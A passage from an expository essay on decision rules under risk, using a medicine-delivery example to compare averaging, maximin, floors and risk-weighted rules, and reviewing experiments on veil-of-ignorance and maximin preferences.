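A cautious officer could also transform each value before averaging, so that a gain near the bottom counts for more than an equal gain near the top. Taking square roots does this, and it gives the boat the higher average. But suppose she first adds 100 to every value, as an interval scale allows. The truck's outcomes are now worth 100 and 106, and their square roots average about 10.148. The boat's are worth 102 and 103, and their square roots average about 10.124. She should now send the truck, although the outcomes are the same.

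The ranking changes because the square-root curve bends sharply near zero and is almost straight between 100 and 106, where averaging the roots is nearly the same as averaging the values. The ranking also changes under the geometric mean, which multiplies the n values together and takes the nth root. Diaz lists it among the ways of emphasising low scores. On the original numbers, the truck gets 0 and the boat about 2.45. After the officer adds 100, the truck leads by 102.96 to 102.50. Changing only the unit does not affect either ranking, so both rules work on a ratio scale.

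Some other transformations have the opposite weakness. Suppose the officer gives an outcome worth v a badness of 2⁻ᵛ, so that each extra unit of value halves the badness. The truck's average badness is 0.51 and the boat's is 0.19, so she sends the boat. Adding 100 to every value divides every badness by the same number, so her choice stays the same. But if she divides every value by 10, the averages become 0.830 for the truck and 0.841 for the boat, and she sends the truck.

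The only transformations that solve both problems leave the ordinary average's ranking in place. Suppose the officer averages f(v), where f is strictly increasing, and may face gambles with any values and probabilities. Changing the values leaves her ranking the same only if the new numbers she averages are a linear rescaling of the old ones. So if she adds 1 to every value, f(v + 1) must equal c × f(v) + d for some fixed c and d, with c positive. Each step of f, such as f(2) − f(1), is then c times the step before it. If she doubles every value, f(2v) must likewise be a linear rescaling of f(v), so each of its steps must also be c times the one before. But each of those steps covers two of the old ones, so it must be c² times the one before. Since c² equals c, c must be 1, and all the steps are equal. The argument works for steps of any size, so f is a straight line, and averaging f(v) ranks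 plans exactly as averaging v does.

The officer might reply that her caution concerns the outcomes themselves, so if someone adds 100 to her values, she will subtract it again before taking square roots. This is a good reply, but it commits her to saying which outcome is the true zero. She gave 0 to losing the medicine only because it was the worst of four outcomes. If she now gives the driver's drowning −10, that value has no real square root. Rank-weighted averages let her be cautious without choosing a true zero.

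| Rule | Truck {0, 6} | Boat {2, 3} | Ranked first | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 2 | boat | ordinal |
| Leximin | 0, then 6 | 2, then 3 | boat | ordinal |
| Quantile, p up to ½ (includes the lower median) | 0 | 2 | boat | ordinal |
| Quantile, p above ½ | 6 | 3 | truck | ordinal |
| Hurwicz, weight w on the best | 6w | 2 + w | truck if w > 0.4 | interval |
| Worst and average, weight m on the worst | 3 − 3m | 2.5 − 0.5m | truck if m < 0.2 | interval |
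| Expected shortfall, worst three quarters | 2 | 2.33 | boat (truck if the share is above 5/6) | interval |
| Risk-weighted average, r(p) = p² | 1.5 | 2.25 | boat | interval |
| Average of square roots | 1.22 | 1.57 | boat | ratio |
| Floor at the late boat, then average | excluded | 2.5 | boat | interval |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | truck | interval |

### Where would the weights come from?

A compromise can let the officer treat a loss as more serious than an equal gain without throwing away the leaflet or treating one chance in a million like an even chance. The risk-weighted average with p² does all of this and needs no richer scale than the ordinary average.

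The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that rules with this kind of "global" risk aversion typically violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, you ought to choose an option if you ought to choose it supposing that some event happens and also supposing that it doesn't, provided you can't influence the event. Suppose there is an even chance that a helicopter will reach the village and treat everyone, whatever the officer sends. If it comes, the outcome is worth 6 with the truck and 6.1 with the boat, because the boat also brings a little extra. If it doesn't come, she faces her original choice and prefers the boat, by 2.25 to 1.5. The boat is therefore better in both cases, but when the rule is applied to all the possibilities at once, the truck is worth about 3.38 and the boat about 3.34. She sends the truck, even though she will wish she had sent the boat once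 she learns whether the helicopter is coming.

The helicopter is no help in the case where the choice of vehicle matters most. This makes it less plausible to argue that the helicopter makes the whole situation safer and so makes it reasonable to take a risk. That argument was plausible for the visiting doctors, who came only if the bridge failed. Neither the minimum nor the probability-weighted average leads to this conflict.

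The other objection is that the choice of weights needs a justification. On Hurwicz's rule, an officer with a w of 0.35 sends the boat and a colleague with a w of 0.45 sends the truck, though they agree about every outcome and probability. The rule doesn't settle which of them is right. The officer could find her own weight by asking what guaranteed value she would accept in place of the truck's gamble. If the answer is 1.5, her weight is one quarter. Using that weight everywhere would make her consistent, but it wouldn't correct any timidity she started with. The patients bear the risk, so their attitudes seem to matter more than hers. If they disagree, she needs a further rule for combining their weights.

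Defenders of the average face a similar question, since weighting outcomes by probability alone is also a choice. They can defend that choice by appealing to the long run of independent decisions, but no comparable argument supports a w of 0.35. A floor is easier to justify, because the officer can base it on a fact, such as the dose a patient needs to survive. She would still have to explain why a plan just below the floor is ruled out when a plan just above it can win on its average.

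### Choosing an income behind a veil

Rawls expected people who didn't know their place in society to choose maximin, and Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest average. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey began to test these predictions with groups of students in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). *Choosing Justice* reports the full series of experiments, run at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

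Each group had five members. They first read about four principles: the highest income for the poorest, the highest average, the highest average above a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. One practice problem offered four income distributions, each with five classes. The last column here is based on the assumption that the classes are equally large.

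| | Poorest class | Richest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| Distribution 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Distribution 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| Distribution 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximin selects the fourth distribution, and averaging selects the first. Maximizing the average with a floor of $14,000 selects the third, which gives the poorest class $2,000 more than the first and lowers the average by only $400. Moving to the fourth would give the poorest class another $1,000 but lower the average by another $3,000, so it's understandable that someone might stop at the third.

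In the basic version, the students passed a test on the principles and then made four choices alone. They drew slips from a bag to learn which income class they were in, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. Next, they spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which principle should govern a larger payment to the group. The choice had to be unanimous and by secret ballot. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Some versions made the low incomes lower, presented the payments as losses from a $40 credit, or left out every mention of justice.

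Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78 per cent chose a floor with averaging above it. Ten groups chose the highest average, and one chose maximin. Another seven groups failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where the experimenters called for a vote after five minutes.

This is strong evidence that people like floors in such a setting, but much weaker evidence about where a floor should be. The groups agreed on having a floor far more readily than on its amount, which must be set before the rule can be used. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, close to the poverty line of the time, but $19,700 in Warsaw. Even within Maryland, the standard deviation was $3,900.

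The students' reasons also fit income better than the flooded village. They wanted nobody to starve, but they also worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, and many thought that people were entitled to what they earned. Incentives and entitlement don't apply to a bridge, so some of the support for averaging above the floor had nothing to do with attitudes to risk. The menu may also have influenced the students' choice, since it described two ready-made compromises next to both extremes, although groups could propose other principles.

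### Looking at the worst case

In 2016, the psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues compared how people distribute income with how they choose gambles. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, participants divided payoffs among three other people and chose lotteries for themselves. Those who favoured the worst-off person when dividing payoffs often also chose the lottery with the highest minimum prize. Those who favoured the largest total took riskier lotteries that paid more on average. Whatever they chose, participants tended to focus most on the lowest payoff. Brain scans linked this focus to a region near the right ear that is active when people take another person's perspective.

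People can pay attention to the worst case without judging by it. In their commentary *From risk to fairness*, Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) point out that the participants who maximised totals also looked at the worst payoff, but seem to have used the information differently. An officer who averages has to know the worst value too. They add that choosing maximin never reduced the total by very much in these experiments. They doubt that people would still choose it if it barely helped the worst-off and drastically reduced the total, and suspect that many would then turn out to hold a mixed view that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

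*Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* later estimated such a mixture from the gambles that 60 participants chose for themselves and for another person. Most gave weight to both the minimum and the expected value, much like an officer with an m above 0, and the weights did not differ detectably between the two conditions. In Kameda's experiments, by contrast, people followed maximin more often when dividing payoffs among others than when gambling for themselves. The extra caution may therefore come from dividing payoffs between people rather than from acting on someone else's behalf. The officer is acting on other people's behalf, but the uncertainty about the bridge and the river is not about who gets what.

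People also seem to care about the minimum itself, not only about spread. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, participants passed over the allocation with the largest total 73 per cent of the time, and a model that included the minimum predicted their choices better than one that included the variance. The preference was weaker when people divided harm. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, the 68 participants could give one person a large share of harm or spread a larger total over a group. They spread it in 59 per cent of the trials, and on average assigned the group 68 seconds more harm in total than they assigned to single individuals.

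The veil of ignorance connects these findings to plans. *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) states that, for someone who doesn't know her place in society, percentages of a population are equivalent to probabilities in a gamble. If a fifth of the people are poor, she has a one-in-five chance of poverty. But this equivalence doesn't hold for the society as a whole. In a society with a poor class, somebody is certain to be poor and others are certain to gain, whereas the medicine on the truck may never be lost, and if it is, the whole village goes without.

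Money is also easier to average than ethical value, because dollars have a natural zero and a fixed unit. The participants could lose only small sums, with no harm lasting beyond the session. Their weights describe how people handle prizes, and Kappes and colleagues recall Hume's warning that facts about what people do don't imply what they ought to do. If the officer mixes the worst outcome with the average, she needs to know whether her weight on the worst should be above or below 0.2, and she can't learn that from a weight estimated from lotteries for small sums.
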